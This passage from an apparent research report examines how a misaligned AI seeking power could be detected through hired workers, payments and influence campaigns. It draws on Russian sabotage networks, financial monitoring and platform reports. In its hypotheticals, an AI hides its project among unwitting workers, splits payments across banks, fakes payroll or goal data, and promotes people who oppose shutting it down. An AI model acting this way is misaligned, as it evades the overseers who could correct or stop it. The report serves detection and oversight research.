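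There may be nobody to convict in the pyramid scheme, because neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, the AI isn't a legal person, and the workers may not have known what they were part of.

Krook's full analysis adds two scenarios, one in which a user asks for a crime and one in which a group of users gives instructions together. It considers the liability of the user, the AI, the developer and the worker in all five scenarios, which makes 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one outcome, liable in ten only with the necessary knowledge, intent or negligence, and not liable in nine. This count overstates the liability gap, because five of the nine are the AI, counted once per scenario.

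Criminal law may not help if the AI breaks no law. Renting a storage unit and connecting servers are both legal, so a bid for power could get quite far before anyone had a crime to report.

After a crime, the worker may be the only human the police can identify. Krook suggests that the worker could be a useful witness, because the agent might have told them that it was departing from its user's instructions. That would help with attribution, although the agent's claim could be false. Krook also thinks that courts may eventually expect workers to take reasonable care when an AI agent hires them, for instance by asking about a huge transfer of money before accepting it. If so, more workers would ask what a job was for.

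### What secrecy costs

Twenty workers who all know one another have 190 links between them. If each knows only the organiser, there are 20 links. A worker who talks to the police could name nineteen colleagues in the first group and none in the second.

Keeping people apart slows the movement of money, materials and other resources through a network, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Some groups accept this delay. Research on the suffragettes, who campaigned for British women's right to vote, suggests that their network became sparser as they became more militant.

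Price-fixers face a similar choice. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied a 1950s conspiracy among American makers of heavy electrical equipment, which involved 40 manufacturers according to openscienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. In 1993, they concluded that the need for concealment shaped the conspirators' networks more than the need for efficiency, although how much information members had to exchange also mattered.

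The criminologist Carlo Morselli and his colleagues argued in 2007 that the balance depends on a group's aims. Drug traffickers accept more contact because they want a quick return, while terrorists can wait longer and stay further apart. Manzi and Calderoni's recent work on drug trafficking starts from the same trade-off, in which sharing information increases exposure and dividing it makes the group less flexible. But the choice between the two may not be simple. *Dark Network Resilience in a Hostile Environment* (2015) followed Noordin Top's terrorist network over time and found that its structure changed in far more complex ways than much of the literature suggested.

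An AI would avoid some of these drawbacks because it could direct all twenty workers itself, without trusted deputies. But the workers still couldn't correct its mistakes. An electrician who believes that a storage unit is for furniture has no reason to mention that it gets too hot for computers. The organiser's account would also connect every job, so an investigator who gained access to it could find all twenty workers.

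### Saboteurs hired online

European governments have accused Russia of hiring strangers over the internet to commit sabotage, which Moscow denies. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank GLOBSEC, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people who took part. About 95 percent of them had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and money was the main motive. Recruits often began with a simple task for very little pay, then moved on to bigger tasks for more money.

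*Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains how organisers can divide an operation among recruits. One recruit might watch the target and another acquire materials, while others carry out the attack or publicise it online.

The recruits in a London arson case knew what they were doing but not who they were doing it for. On 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse that held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. They filmed the fire, and the video reached Dylan Earl, aged 20, who was in contact with the Russian paramilitary group Wagner. According to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026), British investigators found that the three did not know they were working for Russia. ICCT classes the group Earl led as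 believers in Russia's cause. If both accounts are right, an organiser who believed in that cause was directing people who didn't know they were serving it.

The tasks in a German case were closer to the harmless-looking ones in the definition. Blasshofer and Reichert reported for Reuters that three Ukrainian men were involved in sending two parcels to Ukraine containing GPS trackers and spare car parts. Prosecutors said the trackers were meant to reveal transport routes to Russian secret services, and that parcels designed to catch fire would follow. The plot came to light before those were sent. In August 2026 a court in Stuttgart convicted the man who had brought in the other two, but acquitted those two because nobody could prove they knew about the sabotage plot (Muller, 2026, *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russia parcel plot*).

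*Russia's Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that more than half of the 131 people covered in an earlier edition of the ICCT study knew exactly who they were working for. In the newer edition, ICCT identifies 26 believers, all but one of whom knew that their client was Russian intelligence. The youngest recruits often did not know this. Money can evidently buy a good deal of help even from people who know the purpose.

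### How the sabotage cases came to light

The recruits were less isolated than the phrase "disposable agent" suggests. About 90 percent of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) studied 145 agents and found that more than a third took part in several operations. Any recruit who takes part in two operations gives investigators a link between them. Schuurman also found that the networks were strongly hierarchical and compartmentalised, but careless security sometimes exposed direct links to Russian intelligence.

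Objects leave a trail as well. VSquare's *Crossing NATO Lines* traces one parcel from a 2024 bomb plot, carried by a courier company from Narva in Estonia to Riga in Latvia. The article identifies a man who received it, but not the sender. It remains unclear whether the explosives were already inside when the parcel left Narva.

Lrytas' *Perspėja* (2026) describes how journalists at the Polish news site Vot Tak found a network of recruiters on the messaging app Telegram through its offers. The network offered $1,500 to $3,000 for setting fire to targets such as NATO equipment.

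Many cases become public late, some only when an investigation ends. ICCT added 41 incidents in its February 2026 update, and 29 of them dated from before the second half of 2025. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified who was responsible.

The people who were caught may also differ from those who weren't. Riehle (2026), in *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, warns that attention to low-level agents can obscure unidentified recruits who are moving on to more complex work. Academic research gives little guidance on how much remains hidden. The conference paper *Conspiracies as Structure and Perception* notes that researchers have paid more attention to how covert networks organise themselves than to how people discover them.

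These cases probably overstate the chance of catching an AI that was quietly assembling a data centre. A fire gives the police a reason to investigate and a place to start, but four people who did lawful jobs and received their pay would have nothing to report.

### Signs of a hidden whole

Separate jobs can have several things in common that point to one employer, but each also has innocent explanations.

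| What connects the jobs | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One payer behind several client names | Banks and payment companies | A staffing agency |
| The same wording or return address | Job sites | Clients who use the same software |
| Deliveries and visits to one place | Couriers, landlords and neighbours | A new business |
| Workers who find that their jobs fit together | The workers | An employer who values privacy |

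Deliveries may be the hardest sign to avoid for a physical project, because the servers and the electrician both have to reach the building. Unrelated jobs would rarely go to the same address by chance. If people in a town order 1,000 small jobs online each month, scattered at random over 50,000 addresses, some address would receive three or more in the same month only about once every fifteen months.

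Someone moving house might hire a van driver, an electrician and a cleaner in the same week, but would normally hire all three under one name. Three such jobs at one address for three apparently unrelated clients would be more unusual, at least outside shared houses and office blocks.

Workers can notice things that no company has on record. The electrician might meet the person unloading the servers and discover that they have different clients and that nobody has met either one. They would still need a reason to think this mattered and someone to tell. Newswav's *Low-level agents in Germany* reports that in 2025 four German security agencies publicly warned people against becoming "low-level agents" for foreign powers. A similar warning about AI employers would have to be more specific, since AI agents also hire people for ordinary work.

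No single organisation would probably see all these connections. RUSI argues that in the Russian cases, police investigate a warehouse fire as arson while someone else treats the surveillance of a military site as espionage. Each label is reasonable, but handling the incidents separately can hide a campaign. The commentary recommends that border agencies, police, financial investigators, intelligence services and infrastructure operators compare recruitment methods, funding and targets across incidents.

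When an AI agent commissions the jobs, job sites, payment companies and couriers would also have to contribute records. So would AI developers, because if one agent wrote all four adverts, they may all be in one account's logs. These companies can't freely share their customers' records, so an authority with the power to request the records would probably have to combine them. It would first need grounds for suspicion, and four lawful jobs in one town might not provide any.

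## Payments and what financial monitoring can trace

An electrician and a delivery driver working on a project split into separate tasks may never meet, but if one account pays them both, a bank has a record that connects them. Banks already search such records for signs of crime. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards for this work. Its methods mostly assume that a person, or a company run by people, controls each account.

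### How financial monitoring works

Monitoring starts before a customer makes a payment. FATF's standards require banks to identify each customer from reliable, independent evidence, a process called "know your customer". The check relies on that customer keeping control of the account. An AI agent can use an account whose owner passed the check honestly, or it can ask a human ally to open one. It might also invent a customer. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes criminals in one country who combined details of their victims and of suspects into new identities, got these past facial recognition, and opened bank accounts with them.

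Once the account is open, the bank looks for payments that don't fit what it knows about the customer. It reports suspicious ones to a financial intelligence unit, a national office that collects reports from many firms. This monitoring depends on customers having habits. A teacher who normally pays rent and buys groceries will stand out by wiring $40,000 abroad, but nobody yet knows what is normal for an agent. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) warn in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, that fraud models based on human behaviour become ineffective when agents start the transactions.

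Combining reports can reveal something that no single bank noticed. In one case FATF describes, banks, cryptocurrency companies and members of the public complained about the same investment fraud. An intelligence unit put the complaints together and found that the fraudsters had faked a news broadcast, with well-known presenters, to promote shares in a fraudulent firm.

Banks also search for known patterns, such as deposits that leave an account almost as soon as they arrive. This is typical of money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, often for a fee. FATF's list of warning signs also includes several customers using the same device and an internet address that doesn't match the customer's profile. Ordinary agents could trigger the last two warnings, because they often run in data centres far from their users and may share machines with other people's agents.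 A bank that relaxed its rules to allow for this would also make it easier for a misaligned agent to go unnoticed.

Investigators trace cryptocurrency payments differently. A public blockchain is a ledger on which anyone can see every transfer, but it shows addresses instead of names. Analysts look for addresses that seem to have the same owner, then follow the money until it reaches an exchange that has checked its customer's identity. This method depends on the owner eventually exchanging cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An AI that bought computing power directly with cryptocurrency might never need to do that, but its workers probably would, since most of them need ordinary money for expenses such as rent. Investigators might therefore identify many of the people paid without discovering who paid them.

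### How agents pay

Most agents that shop for consumers use their user's card or account. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a shop can recognise an approved agent. The agent digitally signs its request, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from an approved agent and that nobody altered it on the way. The shop still can't tell whether the agent is buying a server for its user or for a purpose of its own.

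Another system, the Agent Payments Protocol, attaches a signed mandate to the agent's actions. The mandate states who is acting and what the agent may do, including any limits. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend letting the AI propose payments while fixed rules decide whether they go through. Such rules should stop an agent from exceeding a clear limit, but a mandate can be broad. If a shopkeeper lets an agent spend $5,000 a month on "running the shop", a $400 payment for a rented server may well be approved.

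Agents can also pay with stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one US dollar. A standard called x402 lets a website charge for something as part of an ordinary web request, so an agent can pay without a person going through a checkout. Stablecoins can be kept in an "unhosted" wallet, outside any company's accounts. Whoever has the wallet's secret key controls the money, and software that has never passed an identity check can hold that key.

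FATF is already worried about stablecoins for other reasons. In a 2026 update, it reported that they now feature in most known illicit blockchain activity, though this doesn't mean that most stablecoin payments are illicit. Cryptocurrency was rare on RentAHuman in February, where Mehta and Deshkumar found 290 of the 303 jobs priced in dollars or euros and 13 in cryptocurrency, including three in a stablecoin.

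Buying computing power is an ordinary use of agent payment systems. In March, Visa (2026) added card payments to a protocol for automated purchases and gave computing power and cloud resources as examples of what agents buy. Paying for servers is therefore weak evidence that an agent is seeking power, unless its user didn't want them.

### Knowing whose agent it is

Payment companies now talk about "know your agent" checks. In September, Ant International (2026) announced that it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a common approach. They want to link every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business, test it against security and behavioural requirements, and monitor its transactions continuously. In *Know your agent*, Gordon (2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of the related company Ant Digital Technologies, on the questions a bank must ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong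 to? Who authorized it?"

The answers would help with attribution, because an investigator could ask the operator whether they wanted the payment. But a misaligned agent could be correctly registered to an honest operator who has no idea what it is doing. Detection would still depend on the operator noticing something odd or someone else asking about the payment.

A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The law also has no established way for a customer to hand payment decisions to an AI agent, unless the agent counts as a legal person, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

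Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) addressed some of this in November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also asked them to consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls.

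A bank would learn more if it also knew the agent's purpose. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review, which made recommendations to the FCA, lists "goal data" among the data that agents would need to work well in finance. Goal data describes what the agent is trying to achieve, for whom and why. A bank that received it could compare the stated goal with the payments. A misaligned agent could lie about its goal, but it would have to keep its spending consistent with the lie.

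### Paying 500 people $25 each

If an agent hired 500 strangers for $25 each, the median pay on RentAHuman in February, it would spend $12,500. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, but these payments would be small and not in cash. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest requiring human approval when agents make high-value or high-risk payments, but a limit on the size of each payment would let all 500 through. Only the pattern of one payer sending money to hundreds of strangers would stand out.

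Who could notice the pattern depends on how the agent paid:

- If it paid through a hiring site, its bank might record only one payment to the site. The site, and perhaps its payment company, would have the full list of workers.
- If it made 500 bank transfers, its own bank would have the list.
- If it used a stablecoin on a public blockchain, anyone could see 500 transfers from one address, but no names.
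- If it spread the work across ten accounts at ten banks, each bank would see only 50 payments.

FATF suggests that institutions use network analysis, which maps who pays whom, and share intelligence with one another. Doing both might reconnect the ten accounts, but plenty of honest businesses also pay many people.

| | Ordinary payroll | Survey firm | Agent hiring 500 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
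| People paid | Mostly the same each month | Many new people | Many new people |
| Amounts | Wages | Small and often identical | $25 each |
| Timing | Regular paydays | Bursts when surveys finish | Bursts when jobs finish |
| Related payments | Taxes and pensions | Income from clients | Depends on the project |

The agent's payments look quite different from an employer's payroll, but very similar to a survey firm's payments. Suppose a payment company has a million business customers. At the invented base rate of 5 in a million used earlier, five of them are making coordination-led bids for power. Suppose three of those five pay hundreds of strangers, and so do 2,000 survey firms, delivery apps and other ordinary businesses. The probability that a customer who pays hundreds of strangers is making a coordination-led bid is then 3 in 2,003, or about 0.15 percent.

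The payment company could ask all 2,003 firms for evidence of their business. If 99 percent of the honest firms could provide it and none of the three bidders could, 20 honest firms would remain alongside the three, and the probability that a remaining firm is one of the bidders would rise to 13 percent. But AI can forge evidence, and FATF expects criminals to use it to produce fake invoices and other paperwork. Checking can still work, as in a case FATF describes in which a financial institution asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises. The background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer.

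An agent could also try to look like an employer. FATF warns that criminals could train models on ordinary transactions, such as payrolls, and generate payments that resemble them. If the agent needs only one job from each person, imitating a payroll would cost more than paying for the job. Paying all 500 people $25 every month for a year would cost $150,000, compared with $12,500 for paying them once, and $25 would still be an unusually low monthly wage.

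### Money also pays for persuasion

A coordination-led bid for power usually has to pay its workers, but influence campaigns also buy advertisements and hire people to speak for them, so payments alone do not show that a bid is coordination-led.

The Tenet Media case is an example with human organisers. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to launder money and to violate the law on foreign agents. The indictment alleges that RT secretly sent about $9.7 million to a Tennessee company, which journalists identified as Tenet Media. The company published videos by well-known American commentators, one of whom had a contract worth $400,000 a month. According to the indictment, the organisers told commentators that the money came from a private investor, who did not exist.

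The alleged plan paid commentators to influence the audience and didn't need to change the commentators' own opinions. If an AI's bid for power depended on a campaign like this, it would need persuasion, even though the most visible evidence would be a series of large payments. It might also need coordination if the campaign couldn't work without the hired commentators.

Finding payments does little to distinguish coordination-led from persuasion-led power seeking, but finding none could be more useful. Suppose that 95 percent of coordination-led bids involve paying people, compared with 60 percent of persuasion-led ones (both figures are invented). Finding payments would then favour coordination by only about 1.6 to 1, while finding none would favour persuasion by 8 to 1. However, an investigator would have to see every account the AI could use, including those of its human allies, to be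 confident that there were no payments.

### Fraud uses both kinds of skill

Fraud further weakens the connection between money and coordination, because fraudsters get money by talking people into handing it over. In one of FATF's cases, criminals used deepfakes to impersonate senior executives on a video call and told a company's finance chief to transfer $25 million. The finance chief was deceived about who was speaking, but presumably remained loyal to the company. By the definitions here, that deception alone is neither persuasion-led nor coordination-led. A romance scam is closer to persuasion because the victim becomes attached to the person asking for money.

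After a fraud victim pays, the fraudster often needs other people to move the money. FATF imagines AI agents recruiting and managing money mules, then sending small sums through hundreds of their accounts to launder millions of dollars a month. A bank might suspect persuasion if it saw only the victims' payments, or coordination if it saw only the mules' accounts. An AI could run both parts of the scheme and spend the proceeds on further persuasion or coordination.

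Fraud is also a much more likely explanation than a bid for power. The Tribune's *FATF warns of rising cyber enabled fraud* reports that fraud accounts for more than 40 percent of all crimes in the United Kingdom. Some signs of fraud, such as complaints from people who lost money, are not evidence that an AI was acting for itself.

An AI agent that sends its user's money to a stranger without permission may have been tricked. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* warns that fraudsters can now deceive the AI that someone asks for help instead of deceiving the person. Investigators have to consider this possibility before concluding that the agent had aims of its own.

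### Which features of a payment separate the routes

As with job adverts, the best guide is probably what the money bought. Rent, servers and managers' wages point towards coordination, while advertising, sponsored videos and paid followers point towards persuasion.

A bank usually knows the seller but may not know what it sold. The seller's identity is often enough to tell an advertising company from an electrician. It is much less useful when the seller is a hiring site, because a $12,500 payment could pay 500 people to photograph shopfronts or to promote a political message. The site could tell the difference from its job adverts. Price might help slightly. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median of $1 for social media manipulation and $60 an hour for impersonating someone at work, but these figures come from only five and four postings respectively.

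The timing of payments is weaker evidence. Monthly rent and repeated wages suggest a lasting operation, while a burst of advertising before a vote suggests persuasion. But the alleged payments to Tenet Media continued for about ten months, so regular payments don't rule out an influence campaign.

An AI's income can also help distinguish persuasion from coordination. Thousands of small donations to its cause would be good evidence that it was persuading people, provided the donors knew what they were supporting. Sales income would fit coordination better, though an AI could spend honest profits on propaganda.

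The total amount paid, the number of people paid and the choice between a card and a stablecoin are weak evidence of whether an AI's power seeking is coordination-led or persuasion-led. Secrecy doesn't distinguish the two either, because an AI might hide a data centre in the first case or the source of a campaign's funding in the second.

The description attached to a payment is especially easy to fake. In the Tenet Media case, prosecutors allege that the notes on some transfers falsely described them as purchases of electronics. But the money still had to reach a media company for the plan to work. An AI could mislabel its rent payments in the same way, but it would still have to pay a landlord.

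## Mass influence campaigns and what platforms can detect

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change the opinions or behaviour of many people, often using false identities. Some campaigns leave records of large payments, as prosecutors allege in the Tenet Media case, but one that relies on free accounts and AI-written posts may cost very little. Social media platforms are more likely than banks to notice that kind of campaign because they record which accounts posted what, and when.

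OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers only covert campaigns, in which the people responsible hide who they are or what they want. An AI that argued openly against its own shutdown would also be trying to influence the public, but it would fall outside that category and might not break any platform's rules.

### How platforms find a campaign

Strangers don't normally post the same things at the same times. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, explain that detectors generally look for activity so similar across accounts that the accounts are unlikely to be independent. Investigators can look for:

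- links between accounts, such as several that do little except share one website's articles
- synchronised posting
- shared infrastructure, such as devices, internet addresses or web servers
- tips from journalists, researchers, AI developers or people who took part

Suppose two accounts each post ten times a day at random moments. They would post in the same minute about twice a month by chance, so thirty such coincidences in a month would be strong evidence of a link. Fifteen would be less convincing, because a platform compares so many accounts. A million accounts like these make about 500 billion pairs, and roughly 3,000 of them would have fifteen or more coincidences in a month by chance.

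Real people aren't fully independent either, because they sleep at similar hours and react to the same news. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts. The #keep4o posts would have looked synchronised too, because many accounts made the same demand soon after OpenAI's announcements.

One clue can lead to others. OpenAI's August 2026 investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Some of the accounts seemed to belong to ordinary people but mostly posted the institute's articles. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Another clue was an article that called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and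 several other Slavic languages, so the text was probably a machine translation.

Outsiders can trace some of these campaigns without a platform's private records. Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) examines the digital infrastructure of an Israeli company that sells influence campaigns. The researchers identified a training programme for government employees in Angola that included launching a supervised influence operation.

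### Why detectors look for coordination

A platform can record that someone read, liked or shared a post, but it can't see whether they changed their mind. It also couldn't sensibly ban persuasion, because charities, advertisers and politicians all try to persuade people. Schroeder and colleagues want detectors to focus on where posts come from and how accounts coordinate. Judging the content of posts would require someone to decide what was true.

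A platform might therefore discover a persuasion-led bid for power from the way the bid is organised. For example, it might notice that forty accounts share a server, even though the plan depends on persuading their readers.

The usual name for this kind of evidence is "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which is easy to confuse with a coordination-led bid for power. "Coordinated" here means that the accounts act together. A single program could run all of them without hiring or directing anyone, and the plan would then be persuasion-led under this report's definitions.

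These methods work poorly on a persuasive AI that needs little organisation. If an AI preacher reaches a large audience from one account, the platform has no second account to compare it with. An AI that wins people over in private conversations may leave nothing on social media except posts by people who sincerely agree with it.

### OpenAI's October 2026 report

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

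The Russian campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators set up the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The centre's supposed leader, Mia Clark, didn't exist, but its local researchers were real people. OpenAI concluded that they worked in good faith and didn't know they were working for a Russian operation. Much of what the centre published appeared to be their original work.

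The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Because these reports discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions, OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the centre (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*).

The operators also made fakes, including an audio clip that they released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

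In Peru, the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority and tricked schools into organising activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish news story about the event prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

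The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used their names to offer small and medium-sized outlets articles about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names. It thought the campaign was probably the work of a commercial firm working for a client, but couldn't identify either.

| | Russian campaign | Iranian campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Main methods | Fake documents and audio, impersonation and a front research centre | Articles by seven invented journalists |
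| Main use of ChatGPT | Reports to superiors | Improving articles, pitching them to editors and writing comments |
| People who helped unknowingly | Local researchers and schools | Editors |
| Signs of reach | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response | Articles in about a dozen outlets, but few reactions on social media |
| OpenAI's impact rating, out of 6 | 5 | 4 |

Most campaigns that OpenAI tracks rate only 1 or 2 on a scale of how far they spread, according to Johnson. The International Burke Institute, whose social media posts mostly got few views, was at the lower end of category 3 on a similar scale. Neither scale measures whether a campaign changed anyone's opinion. The operators' own reports are a poor guide to their success, because OpenAI found that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they didn't cause.

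OpenAI also found that campaigns that placed false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. When an editor accepts an article from an invented journalist, it appears under a real outlet's name and real readers share it, so a social media platform may find no suspicious accounts to investigate.

### How to classify the research centre

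The campaign as a whole needed persuasion, because it could succeed only if people in Latin America came to think worse of Ukraine. Someone who saw only the centre's hiring and wages might have thought the operation was coordination-led, since the centre paid people to do tasks and kept the purpose from them.

It's less clear whether the plan also needed the researchers. The operators apparently produced the Bolivian audio clip and deceived the Peruvian schools themselves, and these incidents had some of the clearest effects. If the campaign would have worked about as well without the centre, it was persuasion-led and the centre was a disguise. If people would not have accepted the message without the centre's reputation, the campaign needed both persuasion and coordination. The first reading seems a little more likely, though a front organisation might take years to become useful, and its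 effects would be harder to notice than a government's denial.

As with fraud, whether an AI's power seeking appears to be led by coordination or persuasion could depend on who investigates it. A bank would find a small employer with a false owner, while a social media platform would find fake recordings.

An AI running a similar campaign could use copies of itself instead of the Russian operators. It might still want local staff, because experts are probably more willing to talk to a researcher who can meet them in person. A campaign that needs only a few employees for credibility would remain mostly persuasion-led.

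### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers' bots posted 1,783 comments. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the comments came from dozens of accounts, and researchers reviewed them before they were posted.

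Forum users who post an opinion can award a "delta" to a comment that changed or seriously challenged it, and the researchers counted these awards.

The researchers also personalised some comments. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* describes how one model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their earlier posts, then passed the guesses to the model that wrote the reply. Personalised comments had the highest success rate, at 18 percent. Some accounts pretended to have relevant personal experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor among the invented identities.

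The forum's users didn't notice, according to The Decoder. They found out because the researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators, as planned, and sent them a draft of the results (Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes the wording). The moderators announced it in April 2025 and complained that it broke the forum's rules against bots and undisclosed AI comments. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

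This is good evidence that ordinary readers can miss AI-written persuasion, even in a forum full of people who enjoy finding faults in arguments. It is weaker evidence that Reddit's own detectors missed the accounts, since they might have flagged some without anyone telling the forum.

The experiment was also small. The bots posted about 15 comments a day, so if there were 30 accounts, each would have posted about once every two days. A campaign to change a national debate would need far more activity, which would give a platform more posts to compare. But an AI that needed to persuade only fifty officials could do so with even fewer messages than the researchers used.

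Deltas give a platform some direct record of persuasion, which is rare. Moderators could look for accounts that earn deltas unusually often, but this would also pick out the forum's best human debaters.

### AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues, including Nick Bostrom, expect AI to make coordinated accounts much harder to detect. Their paper, published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared objectives while varying what they say, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

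Older bots often repeated the same text on a schedule, which made them easy to link to each other. In an AI swarm, one account could pose as a nurse who posts about night shifts and another as a retired teacher who argues about football. They would write in different styles, post at different times, and might spend months in ordinary conversations before either mentioned the swarm's cause. Each could also test which arguments got a response and pass those on to the others.

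The Russian state-backed operation that targeted Twitter users in 2016 relied on people instead of AI agents. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and they think AI could overcome some of the limits of such operations.

The paper proposes continuous monitoring for unusual patterns, with public audits. Even if the agents use different words, they have to promote roughly similar views, so a detector could look for separate groups of accounts whose views gradually converge. The AI can't easily avoid this sign without weakening its campaign. But members of a real movement also come to agree with one another, and the paper warns that attackers could train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of a grassroots movement.

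Platforms could test their detectors on simulated swarms, another of the paper's proposals. This would show whether a detector catches the tactics its designers have thought of, but it would be less informative about a capable AI that invented new ones.

The campaigns known so far are less advanced than this. OpenAI wrote that the two it exposed in October "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* reports that some AI-enabled campaigns rely on repetitive, low-quality content that gets hardly any response. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but finds their effect on public opinion uncertain. However, investigators found all of these campaigns, and they would be less likely to find a successful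 swarm.

### Supporters who are real people

Paid human supporters are harder to detect than fake accounts. If an AI buys follows through a hiring site, each follow comes from a person with their own phone, internet connection and posting history. The platform can see that 500 people followed a page this week, but not that each of them received a dollar for it. A celebrity's recommendation might produce the same pattern. The job advert and payment records would show that the follows were bought, but the platform normally has neither.

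A campaign can also encourage people who already agree with it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. A platform could remove the fake personas, but the influencer would remain and might be sincere.

An AI could promote people who already oppose switching it off. If it made a few of them famous, they might persuade others without knowing that it had helped. A platform that treated these people as bots would be wrong, and would give them good reason to complain of censorship.

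### What outsiders can check

Much of the public evidence about AI-assisted campaigns comes from companies' own reports. OpenAI's are often detailed, but its October report didn't name the outlets that had published the Iranian articles. Journalists identified some of them, including Middle East Monitor, where NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists.

No single company is likely to see a whole campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. Outside researchers could compare platforms if they had the data, but the data has become harder to get. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that tracked how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024.

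A researcher who has worked on AI swarms writes in an article carried by ArcaMax that researchers no longer have the platform data needed to detect and monitor this kind of manipulation. The researcher adds that the current US administration has dismantled federal programmes against hostile campaigns and cut funding for research on such campaigns. The claim about data may be too broad for Europe, where the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms for certain kinds of research.

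Platforms may have little incentive to fill the gap themselves. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They favour compulsory audits, but warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. Someone trying to detect a misaligned AI will find it hard to check a platform's claim that it found no suspicious campaign.

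### Whether the campaign is the AI's own

Human operators tend to leave traces of the people they work for. The Russian operators wrote prompts in Russian and asked ChatGPT to help them report to their superiors. Operators in the June report asked for code to automate logins and had the model edit their work reports. An AI running a campaign for itself wouldn't need to report to a boss or bill a client, so these traces might be missing.

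The lack of a visible client is weak evidence, though. Social media platforms see the posts but rarely the internal reports, and a human can write those reports without AI. A misaligned AI could also invent a client to mislead investigators, or work partly through a human who believed they were in charge.

The campaign's message could be more informative. Posts against retiring a particular model, or in favour of giving AI systems more freedom, would be consistent with an AI pursuing its own interests, but they could also come from devoted users or a company that sells the model.

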